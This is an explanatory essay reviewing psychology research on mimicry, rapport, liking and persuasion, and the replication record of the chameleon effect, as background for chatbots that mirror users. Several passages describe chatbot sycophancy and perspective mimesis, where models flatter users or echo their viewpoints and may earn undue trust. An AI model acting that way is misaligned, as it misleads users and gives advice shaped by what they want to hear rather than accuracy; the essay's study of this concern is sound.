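# Behavioral mimicry, rapport and persuasion, and what they suggest about chatbots that mirror their users

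## What are mimicry, rapport and mirroring?

Behavioral mimicry is the copying of another person's movements, expressions or words shortly after they occur, usually unintentionally. *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated* (Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton, 2023) describes a typical case. Anna leans forward as she speaks, scratches her eyebrow and shifts her legs, and shortly afterwards Bob makes the same movements. Probably neither of them notices, but a good deal of psychological research suggests that Anna will like Bob a little more as a result.

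Suppose a student tells a chatbot that her essay is "lowkey a mess". The chatbot, which had started the conversation in complete and rather formal sentences, replies that the essay is lowkey fine and kinda just needs a new ending. People also copy each other in writing. UT Austin's *What Mimicking One's Language Style May Mean About the Relationship* (2010) describes students who answered an essay question in the same style the researchers had used to ask it. A dry, confusing question drew dry, confusing answers, and a "Valley girl" question drew answers full of "like", "sorta" and "kinda".

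Psychologists have studied scenes like Anna and Bob's since the 1960s, whereas research on chatbots that copy their users is only a few years old. That is the main reason for treating the older work as a precedent. If people warm to those who copy them, then a chatbot that picks up its user's slang might win goodwill without giving better answers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) connect human mirroring to chatbots in *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, which starts from the observation that mirroring between people "fosters persuasion through identification". According to *Social signalling as a framework for second-person neuroscience*, people may also like a computer or a virtual-reality character more when it copies them, though the same passage cites a study that suggests otherwise.

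A precedent of this kind is a reason to investigate chatbots, but it settles nothing about them. This is partly because Bob and the chatbot copy different things, and partly because the studies of people in Anna's position measured several outcomes that later writers tend to treat as one.

### Mimicry and intention

*The Functionality of Spontaneous Mimicry and Its Influences on Affiliation* (Kavanagh and Winkielman, 2016) defines spontaneous mimicry as unintentionally copying another person's gestures, postures, facial expressions, accents and mannerisms. *The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999) gave the phenomenon its popular name. Its everyday examples are using a friend's pet expressions and crossing one's arms while talking to someone whose arms are crossed, and it adds that people notice such things only afterwards, if at all.

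Deliberate copying, by a salesperson for instance, can look the same as spontaneous mimicry. Kavanagh and Winkielman argue that the difference still matters to the mimicked person. They see spontaneous mimicry as mainly a way of learning how to act and feel from people worth learning from, so it honestly signals that the mimicker holds the other person in some regard. Someone who copies on purpose to get something sends the same signal without having that regard. A chatbot fits neither description well, because its copying comes from its training and instructions. If there is any intention behind the copying, it is easiest to attribute to the company that built the chatbot.

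The word "mirroring" once had a narrower meaning. Chartrand and Bargh describe how the psychologist Marianne La France distinguished mirror-image postures (one person lifts the right arm, the other the left) from same-side copying (both lift the right). In her classroom data, rapport was associated with mirror-image postures but not with same-side copying. Most writers now use "mirroring" for almost any copying, and writers on chatbots use it for text, where this distinction doesn't apply.

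### Rapport, liking, trust and persuasion

Rapport is the feeling that an interaction is smooth, warm and mutually attentive. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990), the standard analysis, divides it into mutual attentiveness, positivity (friendliness and care) and coordination (the sense of being "in sync"). Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's examples show that an interaction can have one component without another. Teenage boys in a verbal fight attend closely to each other without any warmth. Old friends in a heated argument may be perfectly coordinated but have little warmth at that moment, and strangers who weave past one another on a busy crosswalk coordinate without taking any interest in each other. They also expect new acquaintances to judge rapport mostly by warmth and attention, since people don't expect a first conversation to run smoothly,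 and to give coordination more weight once they know each other.

In their analysis, rapport exists only between individuals and is not a trait of either one, so on a strict reading it is doubtful that a person and a chatbot can have it. But they allow that someone can produce a feeling of rapport in another person by showing attention and warmth without feeling either. A study of chatbot users needs only this one-sided feeling, which it can measure.

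Researchers have not agreed on how to measure rapport. Chartrand and Bargh complain that earlier work "rarely operationalized" it "the same way twice". Some definitions include the copying itself. Drolet and Morris, for example, treat rapport as a state of mutual positivity and interest that arises through the convergence of nonverbal behavior. Under that definition, it is almost a tautology that people who move alike have rapport, and a text chatbot could never produce rapport because it has no nonverbal behavior.

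Liking is simpler than rapport, as it is just a favorable attitude toward someone. Chartrand and Bargh measured it with one question about how likable the other participant was, on a nine-point scale. Liking and rapport overlap, but a person can like a colleague and still find every conversation with them awkward.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), as quoted on UC San Diego's *Trust* page, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Mayer and Davis stress that this willingness is separate from the risks people then take. For example, a user might report in a survey that she trusts a chatbot, but she takes a risk when she takes the dose of medicine it recommends without checking. The concern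 with chatbots is undue trust, which rises without any rise in the chatbot's accuracy or good faith.

Persuasion is a change in what someone believes, intends or does, caused by another's message. People can be persuaded by someone they dislike or do not much trust, and liking an adviser does not guarantee that they will be persuaded.

Experiments show why these should be kept separate. Chartrand and Bargh describe a 1969 study by James Dabbs in which a confederate (a member of the research team posing as a participant) copied one of two interviewers. The copied interviewer did not like the confederate any better, but judged him better informed and his ideas sounder. Thirty years later, Chartrand and Bargh's own experiment on the effects of mimicry measured liking and how smoothly the interaction had gone. It did not measure trust or persuasion, so it cannot show that mimicry persuades.

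Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, collected several of these ratings together. In their first study, where an on-screen character copied people's head and torso movements, rapport went up slightly, but trust, felt similarity, smoothness and closeness did not. They preregistered the second study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Ratings of liking, rapport and trust showed no effect of mimicry, and participants were no more inclined to follow the copying character's advice in a virtual maze. If they had run only the first study and measured only rapport, the paper would have reported a positive result for mimicry.

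### What can be copied

Bob copied Anna's movements, but he could also have copied her way of talking or her opinions. Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the word "imitation". Wicher and colleagues note that some reserve it for the direct matching of bodily movement, while others, especially in fields such as behavioral ecology, use it for copying behavior in general. They take the broad view themselves, and give the example of Anna saying that she likes jazz and Bob replying that he does too.

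Copying is harder to identify in the jazz example than in the eyebrow example. When Bob scratches his eyebrow seconds after Anna, the timing shows who copied whom, but he may have owned his jazz records for years. People seek out others who already resemble them, which sociologists call homophily, and to an observer this looks just like copying. One experiment that Wicher and colleagues review taught participants the artistic tastes of two other people, one who shared the participant's choices 75% of the time and one who differed 75% of the time. Participants rated the similar person as more likable and more trustworthy. Nothing in the experiment indicated that this person had copied them, so the result is about similarity. Wicher and colleagues conclude that few studies have tested copied preferences directly and that there is no specific evidence that such copying, on its own, causes liking.

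A text chatbot has no body, so it can mirror only a user's wording and opinions. In *style mirroring*, a chatbot matches the user's tone, message length, vocabulary, slang and use of small grammatical words. In conversation between people, linguists call it accommodation when speakers adjust their language to the person they are addressing, and convergence when the adjustment makes the two more alike. In *opinion mirroring*, a chatbot matches what the user believes or wants to hear. This includes much of what AI researchers call sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree and to flatter.

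Jain and colleagues divide the second category into "sycophancy", meaning overly agreeable or flattering answers, and "perspective mimesis", meaning answers that reflect the user's viewpoint without necessarily agreeing with the user. Their example of the latter is a model that describes a news article from a liberal angle for a liberal user. The model endorses nothing the user said, and the user may not have stated any opinion in that conversation. Such mirroring is harder to spot than flattery because there is no compliment to make the user suspicious.

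The human research is a poor fit for chatbots. Most of the experiments concern posture, gesture and head movement, which a text chatbot cannot copy. Research on wording is more relevant, but copied opinions, arguably the most important case for chatbots, have been studied least. Copying opinions matters more than copying wording because a chatbot that adopts its user's view of a vaccine changes its advice, while one that starts to write "kinda" can still give the same advice it would have given in formal English.

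### Language style matching

The usual measure of shared style is language style matching (LSM), a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two speakers' rates of function words are. Function words are short, common words with a mainly grammatical role, such as "the", "of", "I" and "not". They suit this purpose because they depend much less on the topic than nouns do, and because people choose them with hardly any thought. Conversations about tax and football, for example, share few nouns, but both need articles and pronouns.

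For a single class of function words the formula is

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a is the percentage of one writer's words that fall in the class and b is the other writer's percentage. Suppose that personal pronouns make up 12% of a user's words and 8% of a chatbot's. The difference is 4 and the sum is 20; 4 / 20 is 0.20, and the score is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Equal rates give 1. If one writer uses the class and the other never does, the score is 0.

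The full LSM score is the average over several word classes. The common version uses nine: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations, and quantifiers such as "many" and "few". If the other eight classes in the example each scored 0.90, the full score would be about 0.89.

The formula depends on the ratio between the rates, not the size of the gap, so 3% against 2% also scores 0.80. In very short chat messages, one missing word can lower the score a lot. If the user writes "not" once and the chatbot's one-line reply has no negation, the negation class scores zero. Slang mostly doesn't affect the score, so the chatbot in the invented conversation could pick up "lowkey" with no change in its LSM.

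More important, the formula is symmetric in a and b, so a high score shows resemblance but not who adapted to whom, or whether anyone adapted. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, address this by having language models take over one side of existing dialogues and measuring how closely each reply matches the turn before it. They compare that score with the scores for a line drawn at random from another conversation and for what the original human speaker said at that point. Because function words are only part of style, they also compare turn length, recurring proper nouns, and how many of the reply's words are new.

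Language style matching (LSM) can change as a relationship changes. UT Austin reports that researchers applied it to the letters Sigmund Freud and Carl Jung exchanged almost weekly for seven years, and could trace the friendship from early admiration to final contempt through the two men's use of pronouns, prepositions and similar words. Letters cannot show whether the matching strengthened the friendship or only reflected it.

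### What a chatbot is

These chatbots run on language models, which are programs that predict what comes next in a text. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. The model then produces text by making one prediction after another, each based on the conversation so far. That conversation includes the user's messages, and the likeliest continuation of a slangy conversation is often more slang.

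A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not reliably good at answering questions, so developers train it further on examples of helpful answers and on human ratings. In the common form of the rating stage, people compare answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the adjustment favors agreement too. Models trained this way are usually called instruction-tuned, and in tests by Blevins and colleagues they generally matched the style of a conversation less closely than the versions that were only pretrained.

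A company that offers a chatbot can also steer it with a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user normally does not see. The prompt might tell the model to be brief, to stay on the subject of banking, or to match the user's tone. Some products also store details from earlier conversations and supply them to the model later, so a user who mentions her politics in March may get answers shaped by them in June.

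## Does being mimicked make people like the mimicker?

The usual evidence that being mimicked makes people like the mimicker is Chartrand and Bargh's 1999 paper, which contains three experiments. Only one of them studies people who are copied. The other two study people who copy others, and showing that people copy each other is not evidence that they enjoy being copied.

Earlier researchers, such as Marianne La France in her classroom studies, had mostly watched people who were already talking and noted who shared a posture. Chartrand and Bargh point out that these observations establish little. Only one statistical test had compared the amount of shared posture with what chance would produce, and it found no more than chance predicts. Observers also couldn't tell who had copied whom, or whether anyone had, since people in a hot room might all fan their faces without copying each other.

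### Experiment 1: people copy strangers

Chartrand and Bargh told 39 psychology students at New York University that they were helping to develop a psychological test based on photographs. Each student spent about ten minutes taking turns with a partner to describe pictures cut from magazines, then repeated the task with a second partner. Both partners were confederates who recited memorized descriptions, including rehearsed pauses and "umms". One rubbed their face throughout while the other shook a foot, and only one of them smiled. Neither made much eye contact, because the researchers didn't want to give the students a particular reason to seek their friendship.

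A camera filmed only the student, so the two judges who later counted the student's movements could not know what the confederate had been doing. It also filmed the student sitting alone for a minute beforehand, so that the analysis could adjust for how much each student fidgeted anyway.

Usable data came from 35 students. They smiled 1.03 times a minute with the smiling confederate and 0.36 times with the neutral one, F(1, 34) = 20.31, p < .0001. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the confederate's behavior had no influence.) They also rubbed their faces more with the face-rubber and shook their feet more with the foot-shaker, F(1, 34) = 9.36, p = .004. Tested separately, face rubbing was significant (p < .025), while foot shaking just missed the usual .05 threshold (p = .06). The judges' counts of face rubbing agreed only moderately (r = .50 on average),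 since it is hard to tell whether someone touching their face is rubbing it, scratching an itch or fixing their hair.

The students also copied the confederate who didn't smile. They performed that confederate's habit 0.56 times a minute when the two were together, compared with 0.40 times a minute when they were with the smiling confederate, who had the other habit (p = .05). In interviews afterwards, none of them mentioned the foot or face movements, although one remembered some hand gestures and two remembered a slouch. Chartrand and Bargh conclude that people copy strangers without noticing and without wanting to be liked. The confederates didn't copy anyone, so the experiment cannot show how it feels to be copied.

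### Experiment 2: copied people report more liking

Experiment 2 reversed the roles. In a single 15-minute session with the same photographs, a female confederate either mirrored the student's posture, movements and mannerisms or sat in a relaxed, neutral position with both feet on the floor. Either way, she avoided eye contact and kept a neutral face. The student then filled in a questionnaire in a separate room. The two questions of interest were about how likable the other participant was and how smoothly the interaction had gone, and they were mixed in with eight about the task.

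The analysis included 72 of the 78 students, and the confederate had copied 37 of them. The students she copied rated her likability at 6.62 out of 9 on average, against 5.91 in the control condition, F(1, 70) = 5.55, p = .02. They also rated the interaction as smoother, at 6.76 against 6.02, F(1, 70) = 4.08, p = .05. Both differences are about 0.7 of a point, or roughly half a standard deviation, which is a respectable effect for a psychology experiment but not a dramatic one.

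The confederates knew which students they were copying and may have been warmer toward them. Chartrand and Bargh did not tell the confederates the hypothesis. They also filmed 22 of the sessions and asked two judges, who did not know the hypothesis either, to rate the confederate's eye contact, smiling, friendliness and apparent liking for the student. No rating differed significantly between conditions, and three of the four were slightly lower when the confederate was copying. This is somewhat reassuring, but with 11 sessions in each condition, the check could have detected only a fairly large difference.

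Hardly any of the 37 students noticed the copying. One mentioned that the confederate had crossed her legs, as the student had, and said this seemed normal.

The result also seems to conflict with earlier work by La France and a colleague, who found that strangers who shared postures reported less rapport. Chartrand and Bargh reply that those strangers were only sitting in the same waiting room. If that explains the difference, people have to be interacting for mimicry to increase liking. This is plausible, but Chartrand and Bargh did not test it.

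### Experiment 3: perspective-takers copy more

The last experiment tested which people copy most. A confederate rubbed her face and shook her foot throughout the photograph task, and 50 students (of an original 55) then completed an empathy questionnaire with separate scales for perspective-taking, the habit of trying to see things from another person's side, and empathic concern, the tendency to feel sorry for people in trouble. Students above the median for perspective-taking rubbed their faces 1.30 times a minute, against 0.85 for the rest, and shook their feet 0.40 times, against 0.29 (F(1, 48) = 3.85, p = .05 for the two behaviors together). Empathic concern made no difference to how much students copied her.

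Chartrand and Bargh had predicted both results. If perceiving a behavior leads people to copy it, those who pay closer attention to others should copy more, regardless of how much sympathy they feel. But every student met a confederate with both habits, and the researchers report no adjustment here for how much each student fidgets alone, so people who score high on perspective-taking may just be more restless.

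The paper's evidence relevant to persuasion comes from Experiment 2, in which one sample of students answered two questions, with p-values of .02 and .05. Effects with p-values this close to the significance threshold often shrink when other researchers repeat the study with more people, so the replications matter a great deal.

### Why people copy

Chartrand and Bargh attribute copying to a "perception-behavior link," in which seeing someone do something makes you more likely to do it yourself, without deciding to. The idea goes back to the psychologist William James, who held that merely thinking about an action makes you more likely to do it. On this account, seeing someone shake a foot brings foot-shaking to mind, which makes you more likely to do it even if you have no motive to copy them.

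In one experiment, participants rapidly typed a practiced sequence of left and right arrow keys. While they were pressing the second key, the screen briefly showed an extra arrow for them to add at the end. They got the extra arrow wrong more often when it matched the key they were pressing, as if doing and seeing relied on the same mental representation, which could not be used for both at once. Some patients whose brain damage has impaired their deliberate control of behavior involuntarily repeat other people's words and gestures, which suggests that copying doesn't depend on that control.

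The evidence from priming, in which researchers expose people to words and watch what they do next, is more doubtful. Bargh and two colleagues gave students a supposed language test containing words about rudeness, politeness or neither, then put them in a situation where they had to interrupt a conversation or wait. In the rude group 67% interrupted, compared with 38% of the neutral group and 16% of the polite group. In a companion study, students who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly down the hallway, a result that has since become one of the most disputed in social psychology. Even if the results are taken at face value, such studies leave open whether the words affect behavior through perception or by some separate route, as Chartrand and Bargh concede.

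The perception-behavior link explains why Bob mimics Anna, but not how Anna reacts. Chartrand and Bargh propose that the link exists partly as "a kind of natural 'social glue'". In their view, people automatically come to behave alike, and this produces empathy and liking without anyone intending it. They relate this to the human need to belong, and suggest that group members who act like the others are less likely to stand out and be excluded.

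Later researchers kept the phrase but gave more weight to what the mimicker wants. In *How imitation moves*, Majdandžić, Rauchbauer and colleagues credit a 2003 paper by Jessica Lakin and others with the view that mimicry is an implicit expression of the wish to affiliate. Wicher and colleagues cite studies in which how much people copied depended on whether they already liked the other person and which groups the two belonged to, and others that link copying to making peace or coping with rejection. A purely passive reflex would not be so selective, but a reflex that people's goals strengthen or weaken could be.

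Powell and Spelke (2017) observe that adults often repeat someone's words to show that they have paid attention and understood, as when a waiter says "OK, two espressos". The customer is presumably glad because the waiter heard the order, not because they talk alike. So copying can please people for at least one reason that has little to do with resemblance.

### Three explanations of why being copied might please

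Hale and Hamilton (2016), in a review separate from their virtual-reality study, call effects such as liking "fragile" and outline several models that might explain them. Wicher and colleagues sort the possible explanations into three groups.

One possible explanation is a dedicated mechanism for bodily mimicry. The likeliest candidate is the mirror neuron system, a set of brain regions that respond both when people perform an action and when they see someone else perform it. If Anna scratches her eyebrow and then sees Bob scratch his, the same system might respond twice and somehow make her feel warmer toward him. The evidence for this is thin. In one study, people who had just talked with a confederate who mimicked them showed a stronger brain-wave sign of mirror-system activity while watching actions than people who had worked alone. But later research found that sign unreliable, and other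 studies have linked being copied to regions outside the mirror system. Such a mechanism would also apply only to movement, so it would give no reason to expect that copying someone's words or opinions increases liking.

Wicher and colleagues favor a social learning explanation, in which people continually work out who is "like me" and prefer those who are. A copied gesture is one clue among many, as is a shared taste in jazz. They cite evidence that young children prefer people similar to themselves and expect others to do the same. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which participants made happy or sad faces and then saw clips of people who made the same face or the opposite one. When participants without autism later saw the same people with neutral expressions, a region associated with reward responded more strongly to those who had matched them. Autistic participants showed the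 reverse.

On this account, the process applies to people and should not extend to phones, cars or trees. The account was not designed to cover machines that converse like people, so it leaves open whether the process extends to them.

The remaining possibility is that people like predictable responses in general. Predictable events are easier to process and may be rewarding in themselves. Babies enjoy making things happen, and adults may too. If Bob reliably moves when Anna moves, she can predict his behavior, and she may like it for the same reason she likes an app that opens when she taps it. This explanation doesn't depend on Bob being human or resembling her.

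These accounts make different predictions about a partner who responds reliably but with a different action. People should warm to such a partner if they like predictability, but not if their liking depends on a dedicated mimicry mechanism.

### Does the response have to match?

Catmur and Heyes (2013), in *Is It What You Do, or When You Do It?*, tested this by separating two things that naturalistic mimicry combines: similarity (whether the other person's action looks like yours) and contingency (whether it reliably follows yours). They had a theoretical reason to suspect that contingency produces the effect. When Anna touches her face, she feels the touch but doesn't see her own face, whereas when Bob touches his, she sees it and feels nothing. To detect the similarity, her brain has to work out that these different experiences are the same action, and psychologists don't agree on how it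 does so. Noticing that one event predicts another is much easier, and animals of many species can do it.

The 80 participants, 70 of whom remained in the analysis, sat at a computer that showed a picture of a hand and a foot, and lifted their own hand or foot at random 400 times. For some participants, lifting a hand made the pictured hand lift (similar), and for others it made the pictured foot lift (dissimilar). Within each group, the picture responded either every time (contingent) or on a random half of the trials (non-contingent).

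Participants enjoyed the task more when the response was contingent on their movements (p = .032), but less when the picture matched those movements (p = .033). Contingency also raised ratings of closeness to another person (p = .029) and made people more likely to return the next day for a follow-up, while similarity did neither. Average enjoyment was highest, at 5.69 out of 7, among people who lifted a hand and reliably saw a foot move.

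The study is limited as evidence about liking, because there was no mimicker to like and the closeness question was about the person to whom the participant already felt closest. Among participants with matching responses, average closeness was no higher with contingency (4.74) than without it (4.76). The whole difference came from the dissimilar groups, which averaged 5.06 with contingency and 4.06 without it. The result on helping rests on four people who failed to turn up, all of them from the non-contingent groups. Majdandžić and colleagues add that a screen on which nothing happens half the time may simply be duller.

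Their own experiments suggest the opposite. Participants moved a joystick left or right, or kept it still, during what they believed was a live webcam session with two other players, who were in fact recorded confederates. In one group, one of the players usually moved when the participant did, and usually in the mirrored direction. In the other group, one of the players also usually moved when the participant did, but the direction matched only half the time. In both groups, the second player was a control whose movements were unrelated to the participant's. The first experiment had 64 participants.

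Participants then estimated how many letters were on a screen after seeing both players' guesses. Those in the matching group stayed closer to the matching player's guess than to the control player's (an average distance of 51 against 77, p = .042). Players who merely responded had no such influence. When participants had to favor one player with money, 69% of the matching group chose the matching player, while 52% of the other group chose the responsive player. This difference was not significant on its own, but it was when the researchers pooled the data with a second experiment, in which participants decided how to share out painful shocks. Participants in that experiment also showed more affiliation with the matching player than with the control player.

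The number task is the more interesting result here because it measures influence, but its design doesn't quite separate resemblance from predictability. The merely responsive player moved at a predictable time but in an unpredictable direction, so the matching player was both more similar and more predictable. A player who always moved the opposite way would have been a fairer test. Catmur and Heyes make the same complaint about experiments that use anti-mimicry as the control. If Anna crosses her legs and the confederate sometimes folds her hands and sometimes arranges her hair, the confederate's response is less predictable than mimicry as well as less similar.

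Experiments with infants don't settle the question either. Majdandžić and colleagues note that babies prefer an adult who copies them to one who responds with different movements, but this doesn't show whether they would prefer the second adult to one who ignores them.

Wicher and colleagues raise two objections to the idea that people like being mimicked simply because they like predictability. The idea doesn't explain why people sometimes react badly when they notice the copying, and it implies that a faster response should always be better. In one study, an on-screen character answered participants' smiles and frowns after varying delays, and participants were most likely to say it was responding to them when the delay was about 600 to 700 milliseconds. Quicker responses seemed less responsive, although they should have been easier to predict. People may want a response that feels like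 another person's reaction, which takes a moment.

Resemblance may not explain the whole effect, though the evidence doesn't settle the matter. In Chartrand and Bargh's Experiment 2, the copying confederate moved when the student moved, while the control confederate sat in a neutral position. Students may have liked the copying confederate better because she seemed to be paying attention. If so, the pleasure of being copied comes partly or mainly from responsiveness, and mimicry is just one way of being responsive.

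A chatbot is responsive whether or not it mirrors the user's style, because it answers every message, usually within seconds, and its answers are about what the user just said. If an experiment compared a mirroring chatbot with a slower or less attentive one, researchers could easily mistake an effect of attention for an effect of mirroring. The fair comparison is with a chatbot that is equally responsive but keeps its own style.

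### Shared preferences

When people copy opinions, it is also hard to separate copying from similarity. Farmer, Hertz and Hamilton (2019) ran the experiment on artistic taste, with its one like-minded and one contrary person, in a brain scanner. According to Wicher and colleagues, a reward-related region responded when either person made a choice that fitted their usual pattern, whether that was agreeing or disagreeing with the participant. The region seems to have responded to predictability itself. Yet participants still preferred the like-minded person, so predictability cannot be the whole explanation.

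Other studies suggest that liking the same music brings people together largely because they assume it reflects shared values, and that sharing a rare taste has a stronger effect than sharing a popular one. In experiments on films, participants treated a third person who shared only half their preferences as part of their own group if that person's tastes resembled those of someone who mostly agreed with them.

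Outside the laboratory, one team studied the music that phone customers buy for their callers to hear while waiting for an answer. They had records of who bought which tune and who had heard it when calling a friend. Using a model, they attributed a considerable part of the similarity between customers to copying, and another considerable part to like-minded people calling each other. They could not tell from these data how customers felt when friends copied their choice.

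Wicher and colleagues note that no controlled study has yet compared people who believe a partner happens to share their taste with people who believe the partner copied it. Whether the partner copied matters more for opinions than for gestures such as eyebrow scratching. Bob's agreement gives Anna some reason to think she is right if he reached her opinion on his own, but none if he took it from her.

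## Has the effect held up in stricter tests?

Psychologists who say that the chameleon effect has "replicated" may mean that people copy those they are with, which Chartrand and Bargh tested in their Experiment 1, or that people like those who copy them, which the pair tested in Experiment 2. Only the second claim bears directly on trust and persuasion, and it has been tested many more times.

### Do people copy each other?

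FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replication attempts. Its entry for Chartrand and Bargh lists one attempt, by Förster and others in 2022, with a mixed outcome. Participants copied smiling but not foot shaking or face rubbing.

In late November 2022, Förster and colleagues began collecting data for a preregistered repeat of Chartrand and Bargh's Experiment 1. *Replication of the Chameleon Effect (Chartrand & Bargh, 1999, Study 1)*, by Förster, Felser and Röseler, probably reports the same experiment. It describes the replication as a partial success and mentions limitations in how they ran it.

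Smiling is the least informative of the three behaviors, because people return smiles out of politeness whether or not seeing an action makes them more likely to perform it. The foot and face movements were the distinctive part of the original finding, because nobody has a social reason to shake a foot back at someone. But the original evidence for those movements was weaker. The replication therefore supports the smiling result, which few people would have doubted.

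This doesn't mean that people rarely copy each other. In *Disentangling the Sources of Mimicry*, researchers observed 139 people who each met several partners, giving 618 data points. This let them separate how much a person generally copies others, how much others copy that person, and what is specific to a particular pair. The paper reports substantial differences between individuals. An experiment with one or two confederates and two chosen habits samples very little of this variety, so it could easily miss copying that happens elsewhere, or find more than is typical.

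### Do people like those who copy them?

The published record on the second claim looks favorable at first. *Meta-Analyses of the Intra- and Interpersonal Outcomes of Interpersonal Coordination* (*Journal of Nonverbal Behavior*, 2016) combines experiments in which researchers varied how closely people coordinated their behavior. A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. This one treats outcomes such as mood, helping, liking and ratings of the interaction separately, and concludes that the benefits are robust, except for a few outcomes that concern a person's own state of mind.

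"Coordination" is broader than mimicry, however. It includes synchrony, which means moving in time with someone, so the researchers pooled experiments on moving to a common rhythm with experiments on copied postures. They also checked whether experiments with confederates gave different results from experiments with pairs of ordinary participants. They did this for all of their larger analyses except the one on liking, where it would have been most useful.

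Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research*, pooled 18 experiments on mimicry and liking alone. The average effect was d = 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.05), where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. This would be a large effect for social psychology. It is also larger than the 0.56 they list for Chartrand and Bargh's original experiment, although effects usually shrink when other people repeat the work.

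There are reasons to be cautious about the 0.85 figure. The experiments' results vary much more than chance would explain, and about three quarters of the variation seems to reflect real differences between them. Seven of the 18 experiments, including those with the four largest effects, come from papers that Wojciech Kulesza, a psychologist at SWPS University in Warsaw, wrote or co-wrote. That isn't improper, but it would be good to know whether laboratories using other procedures find effects as large. A statistical test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, found no clear sign of it, but such tests are not very sensitive when the studies are so few and varied.

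The pool also leaves out some unfavorable results. One comes from *The affiliative consequences of same-race and cross-race mimicry* (Majka, White and colleagues, 2020). Participants wrote about either an experience of social exclusion or a neutral topic, then talked briefly with a confederate of their own race or another, who either copied them or did not. The effect of mimicry on liking depended on the confederate's race among participants who had written about the neutral topic, but not among those who had written about exclusion. Majka and colleagues say they could not conclusively replicate the earlier findings and note that few people had tried.

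### Small samples and knowing confederates

Many of the pooled experiments had only about 20 people in each condition. With groups that small, a difference reaches the usual threshold for significance only if it is about 0.64 standard deviations or more. If the true effect were the 0.56 found in the 1999 experiment, a study of this size could detect it only by overestimating it. If journals publish only the studies that overestimate the effect, the published average will be too high, even if every researcher did everything correctly.

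Another difficulty is that a confederate always knows whether she is copying, whereas a doctor in a drug trial need not know which patients are taking the real pill. Wicher and colleagues point out that the confederate's expectations may show in her tone of voice, her pauses or where she looks. Researchers can hide the hypothesis from her, but she may form her own theory after spending an afternoon copying half the participants.

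The perfect confederate, in their account, would hold the same conversation with everyone and copy only the specified movements, without changing her smiles, eye contact or voice. Few people could do this. Copying is mentally demanding, which may alter the rest of the confederate's behavior. She may also find some participants easier to copy, or copy some more because she liked them more from the start. In some studies, participants or observers said that the confederates' behavior seemed exaggerated.

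Some researchers film the sessions and ask judges to rate how friendly the confederate was, as Chartrand and Bargh did. Wicher and colleagues doubt that anyone watching a video can judge objectively how much a confederate appears to like a participant.

### The partner who sits still

Even if a confederate is friendly, attentive and unaware of the hypothesis, the experiment still needs something to compare her copying with. In Chartrand and Bargh's comparison condition, the confederate sat still, which people don't usually do during a 15-minute conversation and which may make a bad impression. If it does, participants could like the copying confederate more either because copying raises liking or because stillness lowers it, and a study with only these two conditions cannot show which.

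In *Mimicry or Responsiveness* (2023), Kulesza, Muniak and colleagues added a third condition. Every nine seconds for seven minutes, a voice told each of 62 students to make a face expressing a particular emotion, while a woman on a screen, actually an actress in a recorded film, pretended to guess the emotion. In one version she briefly made the same expression before writing down her guess, in another she made a different one, and in a third she only wrote.

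The students liked the copying actress best (5.79 out of 7), then the one who made other expressions (5.33), then the one who made none (4.79). Only the difference between copying and making no expression was significant (d = 0.96). Copying did not differ significantly from making other expressions (p = .127), nor did making other expressions differ significantly from making none (p = .086).

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that mimicry differed significantly from both controls, and its discussion attributes the result to mimicry rather than to its absence. The data support neither claim. The responsive actress's results fell between those of the other two, and with about 20 students per group the experiment could not show which of them she was closer to. She was also an odd example of responsiveness, because she answered a happy face with disgust, which few people would enjoy.

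Trzmielewska and colleagues then ran a much larger test with live conversations. Confederates interviewed 538 Polish participants, most of them students, for seven minutes each about their academic experience and behaved in one of five ways. Participants then rated how much they liked the confederate on seven items, each scored from 1 to 7.

| What the confederate did | Participants | Median liking | Compared with copying |
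|---|---|---|---|
| Copied every second movement, about two seconds later | 235 | 5.86 | |
| Sat still | 76 | 4.79 | Significantly lower |
| Moved naturally without copying | 81 | 5.71 | No significant difference |
| Snapped fingers and rotated a pen for about 30% of the time | 72 | 5.43 | Significantly lower |
| Received no instructions about movement | 74 | 5.71 | No significant difference |

(One sentence in the paper gives the first median as 6.86. This must be a misprint, since three quarters of the copied participants gave ratings of 6.71 or less.)

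Confederates who copied people scored more than a point higher than those who sat still, which reproduces the classic result. But confederates who moved about naturally also scored higher than the still ones (p = .003), as did those who had no instructions (p < .001). The still confederates even had a lower median than the ones who snapped their fingers at people, although that difference was not significant. Much of the classic effect therefore seems to come from people's dislike of a motionless partner.

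Copying may still have a modest advantage over natural movement, since the copying confederates came first and groups of about 75 or 80 are too small to rule one out. Confederates without instructions may also have copied participants spontaneously, as people do, and nobody filmed the interviews to check. Two interns collected the data for the no-instruction condition separately, so participants weren't randomly assigned between it and the others. Most of the other confederates were psychology students gathering data for a research course, so they probably had some idea of the expected result.

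The earlier experiments in their meta-analysis show a similar pattern. In 11 of the 18, the control partner kept still, and the simple average of the effects is about 1.0. In the other seven, the control partner moved without copying, and the average is about 0.56. This comparison is crude. All four of the very large effects are in the first group and come from Kulesza's papers, so it is hard to separate the effect of the control from that of the laboratory. At least one figure in the second group also looks doubtful, because an experiment with 54 participants is included at d = 0.62 although its own test gave p = .64, and those numbers are inconsistent for a simple comparison of two groups. Still, if the choice of control matters even roughly this much, a figure for the effect of mimicry means little unless we know what the control partner was doing.

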